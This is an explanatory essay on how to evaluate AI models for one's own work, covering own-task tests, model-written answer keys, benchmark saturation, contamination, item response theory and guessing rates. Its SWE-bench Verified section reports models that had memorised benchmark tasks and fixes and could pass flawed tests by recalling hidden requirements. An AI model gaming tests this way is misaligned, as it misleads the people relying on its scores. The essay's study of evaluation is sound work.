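# Testing AI Models on Your Own Difficult Work, and Why a Strong Model's Answers Make a Poor Answer Key

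## What are the two pieces of advice, and what terms do they need?

An evaluation of an AI system, which engineers usually call an "eval", is a fixed set of tasks and a way of scoring the answers. AI companies publish evaluation scores with almost every new model. Most of those scores come from public benchmarks, which are evaluations for general use that many models have already taken. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions. Terminal-Bench tests agents, which are models that use tools and work in many steps, on tasks at a computer's command line. People choosing a model read these scores because they are free and someone else has already done the work.

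People who think this is not enough give two pieces of advice. The first is to test models on hard tasks from one's own work, and the second is never to let a leading model write the answers that count as correct. These are separate claims, so one could be right and the other wrong, even though both seem to express the same attitude of looking at your own cases and trusting your own experts.

### The own-work claim and the answer-key claim

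The own-work claim is that hard tasks from a person's own work distinguish between models and setups better, for that person's purposes, than public benchmarks do. A setup is everything around the model that the user can change: the instructions, the tools, the documents supplied with the request, how much the model reasons before answering, and the surrounding software. According to the claim, a tax accountant's twenty worst cases from last spring are more useful to that accountant for choosing a model than public benchmarks are, even though they may be useless for finding out which model is more capable overall.

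"Hard" and "own" are also separate requirements in that claim. Tasks from one's own work make the result relevant, but even a relevant test cannot rank models that all get everything right, so the tasks also need to be hard enough to show differences between them. Test designers call a test's ability to separate better systems from worse ones "discrimination".

The answer-key advice is that a strong model's answers should not serve as the answer key, the full set of answers against which everyone else's are scored. An engineer's blog, tianpan.co (2026), puts this most bluntly, saying that model-generated labels should never be the reference set for evaluating a system in live use, because that is the one place where the models' biases must not carry over. The same post accepts such labels for training and filtering data, at least where the answers have a checkable structure and a prompt can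 state the criteria in full. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) recommends that an organisation's "golden set" of examples record the judgement and taste of its most skilled experts.

Some people accept the advice to test models on their own work but only partly accept the advice against using a model's answers as the answer key. HKU SPACE's *Ground truth generation and review best practices for evaluating generative AI question-answering* follows the first piece of advice by starting with the questions that matter most to the organisation and having its own experts write the first correct answers. But having experts write answers for all of a company's documents would cost too much, so the guide then uses language models to generate more, despite warning that this is no substitute for the experts.

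A firm can also follow the answer-key advice while ignoring the own-work advice, for example by picking its model from GDPval scores. GDPval is a public test from OpenAI in which professionals from many industries wrote the tasks and other professionals graded the results without knowing which had come from a model.

The two claims would also fail in different ways, so a test of one may reveal nothing about the other. The own-work claim would be wrong if testing models on your own hard tasks added nothing to what public scores already show about which one to choose. The answer-key claim would be wrong if scoring against a model's answers gave the same results as scoring against a careful expert's.

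### The parts of an evaluation, in one contract clause

Suppose a lawyer acts for a small company that makes hospital software. Its largest customer, a hospital group, has sent a new three-year contract, and clause 14 lets the group cancel if the software company changes owners. The clause is legal and fairly ordinary, but it is bad for this client because the founders plan to sell the company next spring, and a buyer will pay much less if the biggest contract may be cancelled on the day of the sale. The lawyer caught the problem and fixed it, and now wants to know whether an AI model would have caught it too.

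The *task* is the request to review the contract for this client and propose changes. The *context* is the material supplied with the request, here the contract and a few emails that include the founders' remark about selling. Removing the emails changes the task, because nothing in the contract alone shows that clause 14 matters. The *answer* is whatever the model returns, here a short memo. The same model will write a somewhat different memo the next time, so careful testers run each task more than once. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a single attempt a "trial."

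To score the memo, the lawyer needs a reference answer or a rubric. A *reference answer* is an answer that the grader treats as correct. Here it could be the lawyer's own memo, in which the lawyer narrowed clause 14 so that the hospital group could leave only if one of its competitors bought the software company. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, such as whether the memo connects clause 14 with the planned sale and whether it keeps that sale out of any comment the hospital group will read. Many evaluations use both. The *grader* is the person or system that applies them, and the *score* is the result, either a pass/fail verdict or a number.

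A grader can be a person, a piece of code or another language model. Code could check that the memo mentions clause 14, but not whether the advice about it is any good. A language model used as a grader is called a *model judge*. Using one is easy to confuse with using a model-written answer key, but a judge applies the standard that the key sets. The lawyer could write every reference answer personally and still let a model do the marking. This would be consistent with the answer-key claim, though whether the marking is any good is a separate question.

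"Treats as correct" is also weaker than "correct", because a reference answer is somebody's judgement and can be wrong or too narrow. In a test Anthropic describes, its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking under an airline's rules. The model found a loophole in the policy. It failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's view, gave the customer a better result than the expected answer would have. If the lawyer had used a model's memo as the reference answer, and that memo had accepted clause 14 as standard wording, a better memo would have lost marks for objecting to the clause.

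An *edge case* is a rare situation at the boundary of a rule, where the usual treatment can go wrong. In the same contract, one would arise if the founders moved their shares into a family holding company for tax reasons instead of selling them. The owner would change on paper, and clause 14 might apply even though nobody had sold anything. Anthropic's guide for developers recommends tests that mirror the real mix of tasks, including edge cases. OpenAI goes a bit further and suggests inventing edge cases if necessary, when they are rare but mishandling them would have serious consequences.

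Now suppose the contract has eleven other flaws. The founders want it signed by the end of the month and don't want to irritate a customer who brings in a third of their revenue, so the lawyer contests clause 14 and one other point and accepts the rest. This is an *unstated tradeoff*, meaning that the right answer depends on weighing one thing against another, and somebody knows the weights but hasn't written them down. In this case, the unwritten weight is how much goodwill a clause is worth. A memo that objected to all twelve flaws would be right about each of them but would serve this client worse.

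Unstated tradeoffs are one reason the advice so often calls for experts. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a long guide by the consultant Hamel Husain and the researcher Shreya Shankar, recommends that a trusted expert in the field provide the labels for checking a model judge. They argue that such experts know things about the work and its users that no rubric fully captures. They also recommend reading real answers before settling on a detailed rubric, since people often find out what they want only when they see an answer that lacks it.

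### Measuring a model, measuring a system for one use

Husain and Shankar split evaluations into two kinds. Model benchmarks compare general-purpose models on shared tasks. Product evals check whether a particular product, including its instructions, tools and code, does what its makers want. Their example is an agent that cancels customers' orders. A useful test would check whether the agent picked the right order and waited for the cancellation to go through before confirming it to the customer. A high score on GPQA Diamond is little help here, because that benchmark doesn't test how the agent works with this shop's order system. OpenAI makes much the same distinction between "frontier evals", which measure how well its models do across different domains, and "contextual evals", which measure performance in one product or workflow.

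The distinction matters even more for agents, because nobody uses the model by itself. A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's engineers point out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. So two firms can run the same model in different harnesses and get different but correct results.

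General scores still have some value, and Microsoft (2026) recommends them as a first filter in a post for developers. A model that scores 30% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, is probably not ready for serious use, and one that scores 90% probably has the raw ability for complex tasks. The score does not show whether that ability carries over to a developer's own tasks and tools. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on training language models, is more critical of benchmarks. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, he says that when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a leading coding model in the same week of February 2026, the gaps on the headline benchmarks were tiny and did not help people choose between the models. People found the differences by working with them. This is evidence against relying on benchmarks, but it only partly supports the advice to test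 models on your own work, because working with a model for a week is not the same as running a fixed set of tasks and scoring the results.

A US government agency has since taken up the idea of a custom test. In August 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft for comment, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives.

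### Where the advice came from

Much of this started with individuals testing models for themselves. In *My benchmark for large language models*, Carlini (2024), a computer scientist, released nearly 100 tests from his own chat history. They include rewriting a Python function in faster C, turning English sentences into database queries, and identifying an obscure file encoding. He complained that existing benchmarks resembled homework, which he didn't want help with. Most of his tests run the model's code and check the output, so it hardly matters who writes the answer key. He called it a benchmark "for me" and left the measurement of general ability to academic benchmarks. He also did not care whether a model had reasoned its way to an answer or memorised it, though a researcher would have to.

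A month later, Husain (2024) published *Your AI Product Needs Evals*, which advises teams that build products on language models. Its running example is an assistant for real-estate agents. Fixing one fault in the assistant kept producing others, and the team had little beyond impressions to tell whether it was improving. Husain recommended an evaluation specific to the product instead of a generic one, with tests as challenging as possible while still representing what users do. He used model judges too, but kept checking their grades against a person's. A colleague graded 25 to 50 examples at a time in a spreadsheet, and Husain revised the judge's instructions until it agreed with the colleague well enough.

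The engineer Eugene Yan, who has written for much the same readers, begins *Task-Specific LLM Evals that Do & Don't Work* by complaining that most off-the-shelf evaluations barely track an application's performance and don't discriminate enough to be useful. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* (Yan, 2025) reduces the procedure to labeling a small set of real outputs, adjusting a model judge until it matches the labels, and rerunning the evaluation whenever the setup changes. It also gives a warning close to the answer-key claim. Teams short of bad examples often ask a strong model to invent some, but Yan finds these too exaggerated or too subtle to resemble real failures. He prefers to ask a weaker model for good outputs and use its failures.

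Husain and Yan mostly want to improve one product, and choosing between models is a side benefit. For the programmer Edward Yang, who blogs as ezyang, it is the main purpose, as he argued in April 2025 in *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*. Yang adopted Carlini's approach and added a strict rule that a task goes in only if a leading model has failed it. Each task is still easy enough that Yang expected a model to manage it. He can then use the set to judge whether a new model is worth switching to, or whether a change to the instructions made a difference. Yang does not mind if models eventually solve every task, since that would mean they had got better at his work.

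Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, took the argument to managers. In a December 2024 post that Willison (2024) reproduced, he asked whether firms had people ready to run each new model through "internal, validated, firm-specific benchmarks". He made the full argument in November 2025 in *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, published in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He grants that benchmarks together track some underlying ability, but says that some models absorb the public questions in training, that it is often unclear what a test measures, and that hardly any good tests cover writing or business advice. A company would not hire a vice president on exam scores alone, he argues, so it should interview its AI by giving it realistic tasks, running them several times, and having experts assess the results. It should expect to repeat this several times a year as new models appear. Individuals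 can get by on what he calls vibes, the feel for a model they get from trying it on a few favourite prompts.

Mollick's best example is GuacaDrone, a deliberately dubious business that would deliver guacamole by drone. He asked several models to rate its viability from 1 to 10, ten times each. Each model gave quite consistent ratings, but the ratings differed widely between models. Grok and Microsoft Copilot gave the idea high marks, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 were more sceptical. Mollick would have given it a 2 at most. He notes that a steady gap of three or four points would push a company that relies on such advice in a different direction every time it asked.

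The GuacaDrone example has no reference answer. Mollick's rating of 2 is one person's opinion of a startup, and he allows that some companies may want an adviser more willing to take risks. His example therefore supports testing models on one's own questions, but it doesn't address who should write the answer key. A firm could learn a good deal from the ten ratings per model without deciding which rating was right.

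## What can a public benchmark score tell one particular user?

Unlike the guacamole drone, a public benchmark has an answer key, so it produces a ranking that anyone can look up for free. How useful that ranking is to the lawyer with clause 14, or to anyone else with a particular job to hand over, depends on what has happened to the benchmark since its release and how closely its tasks resemble that job.

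### When the leading models all score alike

A benchmark saturates when the leading models all score near the top and the differences between them are too small to mean much. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 text-only benchmarks, chosen largely from AI companies' reports and widely cited papers. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would vary if the benchmark had used different questions of the same kind. If that ratio is R, their saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is indistinguishable from noise and close to 0 when the gap is clear. They classed an index of 0.7 or above as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks scored in that range.

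Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model gets 92% and the fifth-best gets 88%. By the researchers' formula, the standard error of that gap is about 9.5 points, so R is 0.42 and the index is 0.84. This standard error is much larger than the textbook value because the formula uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. The researchers chose this to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. With the full 400 in the formula, the standard error is 2.1 points and the index drops to 0.03.

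So the finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on one choice in the formula. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the alternative, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, but their order from least to most saturated hardly changed, which makes the order the more reliable result. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and those with more questions less so. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to help, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to be sure.

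Some recent scores can be read without a combined index. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's scores as 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The same month, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that tests models and combines each model's results into an index score, dropped GPQA Diamond from its index as saturated.

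If the benchmark was good, saturation can mean that the models have mastered the task, and a user whose work consists of exactly that task can buy the cheapest model near the top. The risk is that a user with harder work sees the same high scores and concludes that the models are interchangeable for that work too.

### Leaked questions and faulty keys

Contamination means that the test questions or their answers were in a model's training data. A contaminated score measures memory as well as skill, and remembering old answers doesn't help a user with a new problem.

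The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from public Python projects. The repaired code is online, and AI companies train on code of this kind. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had released in 2024. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for up to 15 turns about each task, to draw out details that a model could hardly know unless it had seen the task before. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the task's description and the fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5 had access to the real fixes and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for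 such hints.

Carlini didn't mind if a model had memorised the answers, because he could still use them. That reasoning doesn't apply to SWE-bench Verified, since the projects' developers fixed the bugs years ago and no longer need the answers.

The audit provides stronger evidence that models had seen the tasks than of how much this raised their scores. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but does not estimate how many points this added to their scores.

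The same audit found a second fault, in the answer key. The key of SWE-bench Verified is a set of automatic tests that a model's fix must pass. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, had at least six experienced engineers review each one, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that the problem description never mentioned. For example, one task asks the model to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix fails if it gives that function any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. One of these tasks describes a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests also cover two other faults that the original programmer had fixed in the same change.

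The 59.4% applies only to those 138 difficult tasks. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed these and solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Above 83.6%, a model could gain mainly by guessing or remembering what the hidden tests required, so the two faults make each other worse. For example, the tests for one Django task require a parameter that the task description doesn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled both the parameter and the Django version that introduced it while reasoning about the task.

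People wrote these tests, and three experts vetted each task before release. A human answer key can be wrong too, even after careful review.

A benchmark with errors in its answer key can still rank models correctly. When Artificial Analysis (2026) corrected grading errors in several of its evaluations in August 2026, scores rose slightly and the order of the models stayed largely the same. An error that lowers every model's score equally doesn't matter to a user who only wants to know which model is better. The errors in SWE-bench Verified are more worrying because a model that has seen the answers can pass the flawed tasks anyway, and some models may have seen more answers than others.

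### Other people's work

Even a fresh benchmark with a perfect answer key can consist of tasks that the user never does. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks in total. They had a language model match a sample of the tasks to occupations and skills in O*NET, the US government's database of what people do at work. Human checkers agreed with the matches about nine times in ten.

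Computing and mathematics, mostly programming, took up a far larger share of the benchmarks than of the job market, but the reported size of the gap varies. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites the study by Wang and colleagues as showing that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes to fields with 3.5% of US jobs. The study itself puts the field's share of employment at 7.6%. The field's share of benchmarking is about eleven times its share of jobs by the first figure, and about five times by the second.

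The lawyer's own field, legal work, accounted for only 0.3% of the matched examples, and management for 1.4%, although Wang and colleagues classed 70% of legal work and 88% of management work as digital, so that an agent could in principle do it. Tasks that involve dealing with other people were also scarce. The researchers attribute this largely to convenience, since benchmark makers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and check. It is easier to check whether a bug fix passes its tests than whether a contract concedes too much to an important customer.

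The study counts tasks, but a few good tasks may be worth more than thousands of similar ones. GDPval, for example, had the broadest coverage of the 43 benchmarks with only 220 tasks. The study also covers only benchmarks for agents, leaving out ordinary question-and-answer tests. Still, a high average across popular agent benchmarks mostly reflects performance on software tasks.

### Why scores rise and fall together

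That mismatch matters less because the models that are best at programming are largely the best at everything else too. This is the strongest argument against testing models on your own work.

Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they share. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

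Suppose two benchmarks rank the same five models. The winner on the first comes third on the second, the second and third models each move up a place, and the last two stay where they were. The squared differences in rank add up to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. A correlation of about 0.7 therefore means that the strong models mostly stay strong, but the winner can still differ.

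Benchmarks of different kinds agreed nearly as closely as benchmarks of the same kind. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median correlation of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore a decent guide to its rank in coding.

Charles Spearman found a similar pattern in people in 1904, when he noticed that those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability was behind them all. A common factor is one number per person or model that goes a long way towards predicting every score. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for one in AI models using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first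 such sum accounted for about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly even, so it measures how well a model does across the benchmarks in general.

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this idea. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D))), an S-shaped curve, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method estimates all these numbers together from the results that different benchmarks have in common, so two models can be placed on the same scale without having taken the same tests. Near the top of the curve, a large difference in capability barely changes the score, which is another form of saturation.

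The common factor explains only half of the variation, so the lawyer's own test can show something the public ranking doesn't, even if some of the other half is noise. The correlations also somewhat overstate how much the factor explains. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks agree more closely when they cover models from many different years, because an old model loses to a new one at almost any task. The results for one test of how long a task models can complete run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. A user choosing a model in December 2026 needs to know how well benchmarks agree about the few current models on the shortlist, and that agreement is probably weaker.

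Epoch AI's analysis also found a second component besides general ability, though it was only borderline significant. Better results on agent tasks, such as operating a computer, raised a model's score on this component, while better results on vision and advanced mathematics lowered it. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence the component's name, "Claudiness". A user who needs an agent to fill in forms and one who needs proofs could reasonably have picked different models in the analysis, even if those models had the same general ability.

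The analysis offers two explanations for the common factor, which it calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, a single underlying ability drives performance on all tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Public scores look much the same either way, but the difference matters to a user with unusual work. A better model should also be better at hospital software contracts in the deep world, whereas in the contingent world that depends on whether some developer thought such contracts were worth training for. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data somewhat stronger evidence.

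Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity alongside its general one. It also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score even if it is very capable in its own field.

### Ten models on 143 kinds of work

Wan and colleagues at Stanford have come closer than most to testing whether one ranking holds across different kinds of work. They took about 4.5 million chatbot conversations from public collections. They used cheap models first and better ones later to match the conversations to the detailed work activities in O*NET, such as writing program code or developing teaching materials, and to remove homework, jokes and questions that no text model could answer. They judged 91% of a sample of 50 matches to be right. They found at least 50 usable queries for 143 of the 2,087 activities, and made a 50-query benchmark for each of the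 143.

Ten models answered the queries: five from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o3, o4-mini and the open model gpt-oss-120b), three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.1. A model judge compared each answer with one from a baseline model, o3-mini, and rated it much better, better, about the same, worse or much worse. An answer could beat the baseline, so the baseline was not an answer key.

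The rankings were similar across activities. In 37 of the 143 activities, the top model led by a statistically significant margin, and in 35 of those 37 it was gpt-oss-120b. This looks very much like a common factor, which counts against the case for testing models on your own work. If the same model is best at nearly everything, people in different jobs have little reason to run different tests. Some comparisons come out differently (in the CoEval study, three different models led in four domains), but a result covering 143 activities deserves some weight.

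The same results also give some support to testing on real work. gpt-oss-120b was clearly ahead on the work benchmarks but only tied for first place on 500 queries drawn at random from the public conversations. The ten models' scores were also generally further apart on the work benchmarks. Selecting for work made the differences between models easier to see, though it didn't change their order much.

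The spread of the models' scores also varied by activity. In another part of the study, Wan and colleagues had language models write the queries for 40 activities. Scores varied most on instructing and advising people, with "Provide technical guidance to other personnel" showing the widest spread, and least on checking things and keeping records. All three record-keeping activities, including the upkeep of medical records, were in the bottom fifth for spread. However, documenting operational procedures, which sounds like record-keeping, had the third-widest spread. A records clerk who tested these ten models on everyday tasks might well have found no difference between them, while a technical adviser would probably have found one.

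To check their method, the researchers generated queries for 43 of GDPval's occupations and compared the resulting scores with GDPval's own. The average rank correlation was 0.67, about the same as in the five-model example above. They estimate that their queries cost less than $1,000 to write, compared with at least $500,000 for GDPval's. In most comparisons, their scores predicted the GDPval results at least as well as general capability benchmarks did, so matching the occupation helped, but general benchmarks were still useful.

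Some of the agreement between activities could come from the judge. If a model judge is biased towards a certain style, such as long answers with many headings, the same model will do better in every activity, which will look just like general ability. The correlation with GDPval is some evidence against this, because GDPval relies on professionals' judgements.

The study's limits matter more for a buyer today. Wan and colleagues chose cheaper models to save money, and all ten are now well behind the leading ones. The ten models also vary widely in ability, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to o3, which makes rankings agree. Each model gave one answer to one chat message, with no tools or files. The queries were real work from strangers, who were mostly using free chatbots. Nobody chose the queries for difficulty, and the people who wrote them had no say in what counted as a good answer. The study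 is fairly good evidence that models rank similarly on ordinary requests from different jobs, but it didn't test whether the same is true of the lawyer's twenty hardest contracts.

### What a near-tie can hide

The closer two models are on a combined score, the more it matters what went into it. Version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one of the best-known combined scores, gives equal weight to four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work. Half of the total therefore comes from coding and science. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* cautions that the index may not apply to every use.

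In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its older GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 61 on an earlier version of the index, but they differed widely in how often they gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions that lets a model decline. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

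By November, models from rival companies were also nearly tied. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59, with the new GPT-6.2 Astra just ahead of both. In late October, the firm had measured guessing rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high reasoning effort and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59%.

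If the lawyer asked 100 questions about case law that none of the three models could answer, then at those rates Gemini 4 Carbon would give 11 wrong answers, Claude Opus 5.5 would give 50, and GPT-6.2 Astra would give 59. The rates for case law may differ, but a lawyer who might paste one of those answers into a court filing would want to know about a gap that large.

According to Raschka's list, the rate of not guessing makes up 5% of the index, so the 39-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 is worth only about two points there. A modest lead in coding is enough to cancel that difference in the total. No fixed set of weights can suit both the lawyer and a programmer who may care very little about guessing because the code has to pass tests anyway. PRBench, a benchmark of legal and financial questions, has the same problem on a smaller scale, since similar totals on it hide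 different strengths.

The index may leave out other differences entirely. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra ten days after the firm had ranked it second. Most were negative. He thinks the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. The reactions are impressions from people who chose to comment, so they are weak evidence of how common this problem is, but it is worth checking for if your work involves unstated tradeoffs.

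### When the public score is enough

Public scores are good for making a shortlist. A model that trails by a wide margin on many benchmarks will probably also trail on the user's tasks, because of the common factor, and the Stanford results suggest that this holds across a lot of ordinary office work. Testing such a model is usually not worth the time. Microsoft's advice to treat general scores as a first filter fits this evidence. However, a specialised model in the user's field may deserve a place on the list despite a poor overall score.

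A large gap on one relevant component of a benchmark can be enough to choose a model. If guessing is the main danger, 11% against 50% on the component that measures it is a better reason to choose than overall scores of 60 against 59, and it is easy to look up. A large difference in price can also be enough when the work is routine and the leading models can all do it.

A public score is not enough to choose between the last two or three models when the work is unusual or mistakes have serious consequences. A gap of one or two points on an index could come from a slightly different weighting of its component tests. The score also doesn't measure how well a model works with the user's own instructions and tools, because the testers used theirs. The user needs tasks on which the remaining models give answers of different quality, and most everyday tasks don't reveal such differences.

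## What makes a task show the difference between two models?

A task doesn't help anyone choose between two models if both pass it or both fail it. Such tasks are common. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 benchmark questions and dropped 8% of the questions because every text-generating model had given the same answer, usually the correct one. The fewer models on the shortlist, and the closer they are in ability, the more questions will be useless in this way.

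A task cannot rank models that all fail it. In February 2026, a question spread online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) recounts that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. A later test of 53 models found five that answered correctly every time, so the same question was useful for comparing any of those five with any of the other 48.

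### The arithmetic of a useful task

Exam designers have a theory for this, called item response theory, in which an "item" is a single question. Its two-parameter model uses the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI fits to whole benchmarks, but applies it to one question or task:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a model passes the task, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and b is the task's difficulty on the same scale. The task's discrimination, a, sets how steeply P rises as θ passes b.

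Take a weaker model with an ability of 0 and a stronger one with an ability of 1. The formula gives these pass rates for four tasks:

| Task | a | b | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 1 | −3 | 95% | 98% | 3 points |
| Too hard | 1 | 4 | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
| Well matched | 1 | 0.5 | 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| Well matched, higher discrimination | 2 | 0.5 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |

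The models are the same in every row, and only the tasks differ.

A related formula, a²P(1 − P), gives the information a task carries about a model's ability. The more information the tasks carry in total, the more precisely you can estimate that ability. If a is 1, a task the model passes half the time carries 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 units, and one it passes 95% of the time carries 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, about a fifth as much. Discrimination matters even more because the formula squares it. Doubling a at the same pass rate quadruples the information.

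The most informative tasks change as models improve. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues simulated a model's progress through training and found that the most informative questions on one common-sense test shifted from very easy to very hard. They built a method that picks each question to suit the current estimate of the model's ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the method gave steadier and more valid results than random sampling with fifty times as many questions.

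Many public tests are now too easy to show the difference between the best models. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. Hardly any had a difficulty above 1, while the best models had abilities above 3. In the two-parameter model with a = 1, an AI whose ability is 2 above a question's difficulty already has an 88% chance of passing it. The best models in the study included DeepSeek-V3, which newer ones have long since overtaken, so the gap must be wider now.

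Harder questions don't always separate models better, though. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the subjects within MMLU and finds that three of the harder ones, college mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics, had the lowest average discrimination. High school government and politics had the highest. These figures depend on which models were tested, and stronger models' scores might differ more on the mathematics. But a user can't assume that the hardest tasks in the folder are the ones to keep.

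### Real prompts that nearly every model could handle

In 2025 the programmer Graham King ran almost exactly the kind of test that the own-work claim recommends, and described it in *Evaluating LLMs for my personal use case*. He gathered 130 prompts from his command history and chose about a dozen, covering programming, system administration, technical explanations and general knowledge. He ran them on eleven models or model versions, and his script hid which one had written each answer until he had graded it.

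Nearly all the models got nearly everything right. All eleven correctly answered what Louisiana is named after, and six recommended the same film. King therefore chose by cost and speed, and settled on a cheap, fast model for everyday questions. Letting models reason before answering rarely helped, and his explanation was "My questions are easy".

This result saved King money, and grading blind led him to stop believing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model. But he learned little about which model was more capable, because the prompts weren't hard for current models. They were very much his own, but the case for testing models on your own work requires prompts that are also difficult.

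King's hardest prompt asked for a ten-line poem about Florida in the style of Shel Silverstein. The three best poems all came from models that reasoned first, and they were much better than the rest. If King wrote comic verse every day, he would have had good reason to pay for a slower model.

### Constraints that nobody wrote down

People who recommend testing on edge cases and unstated tradeoffs assume that these tasks lie in the useful middle range of difficulty. This is plausible because benchmark makers usually write out everything a correct answer needs, to make grading easier, while requests in real work leave some requirements out. Two models may read clause 14 of the hospital contract equally well, but only one may connect it with the founders' emailed remark about selling the company. The tradeoff makes the task harder still, because a model that objects to all twelve flaws will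 fail however well it knows contract law.

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 tasks of this kind on a simulated iPhone. In one task, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, each wearing one of the colleague's AirPods. Connecting the AirPods is easy, but the model also has to switch the sound to mono and centre the balance so that both listeners hear the same thing. It then has to restart the podcast, because changing the setting pauses it. The user doesn't mention these extra steps, but the model can discover them by checking the phone's settings.

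The lowest-scoring model, the small Gemma 3n E4B, met every requirement on 4.9% of tasks, and the highest-scoring, GPT-5.2-pro, did so on 48.3%. Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5 scored 44.9%, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 20.5% and 33.7%. However, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a task only if at least one leading model had failed it and at least one had passed it completely, so some of the spread comes from how they selected tasks. Their results show that people can find tasks with unstated requirements that separate models, but not how often such tasks would do so without that selection.

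A model can also pass these tasks for a bad reason. One that always recommends driving will get the car wash question right without taking the car into account. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a few words. The hidden constraint applies in one version but not in the other. For example, someone going to the car wash only to buy a gift card doesn't need to bring the car. They scored each model on how often it chose the constrained option (driving, in this example) when the constraint applied, minus how often it chose that option when the constraint didn't apply.

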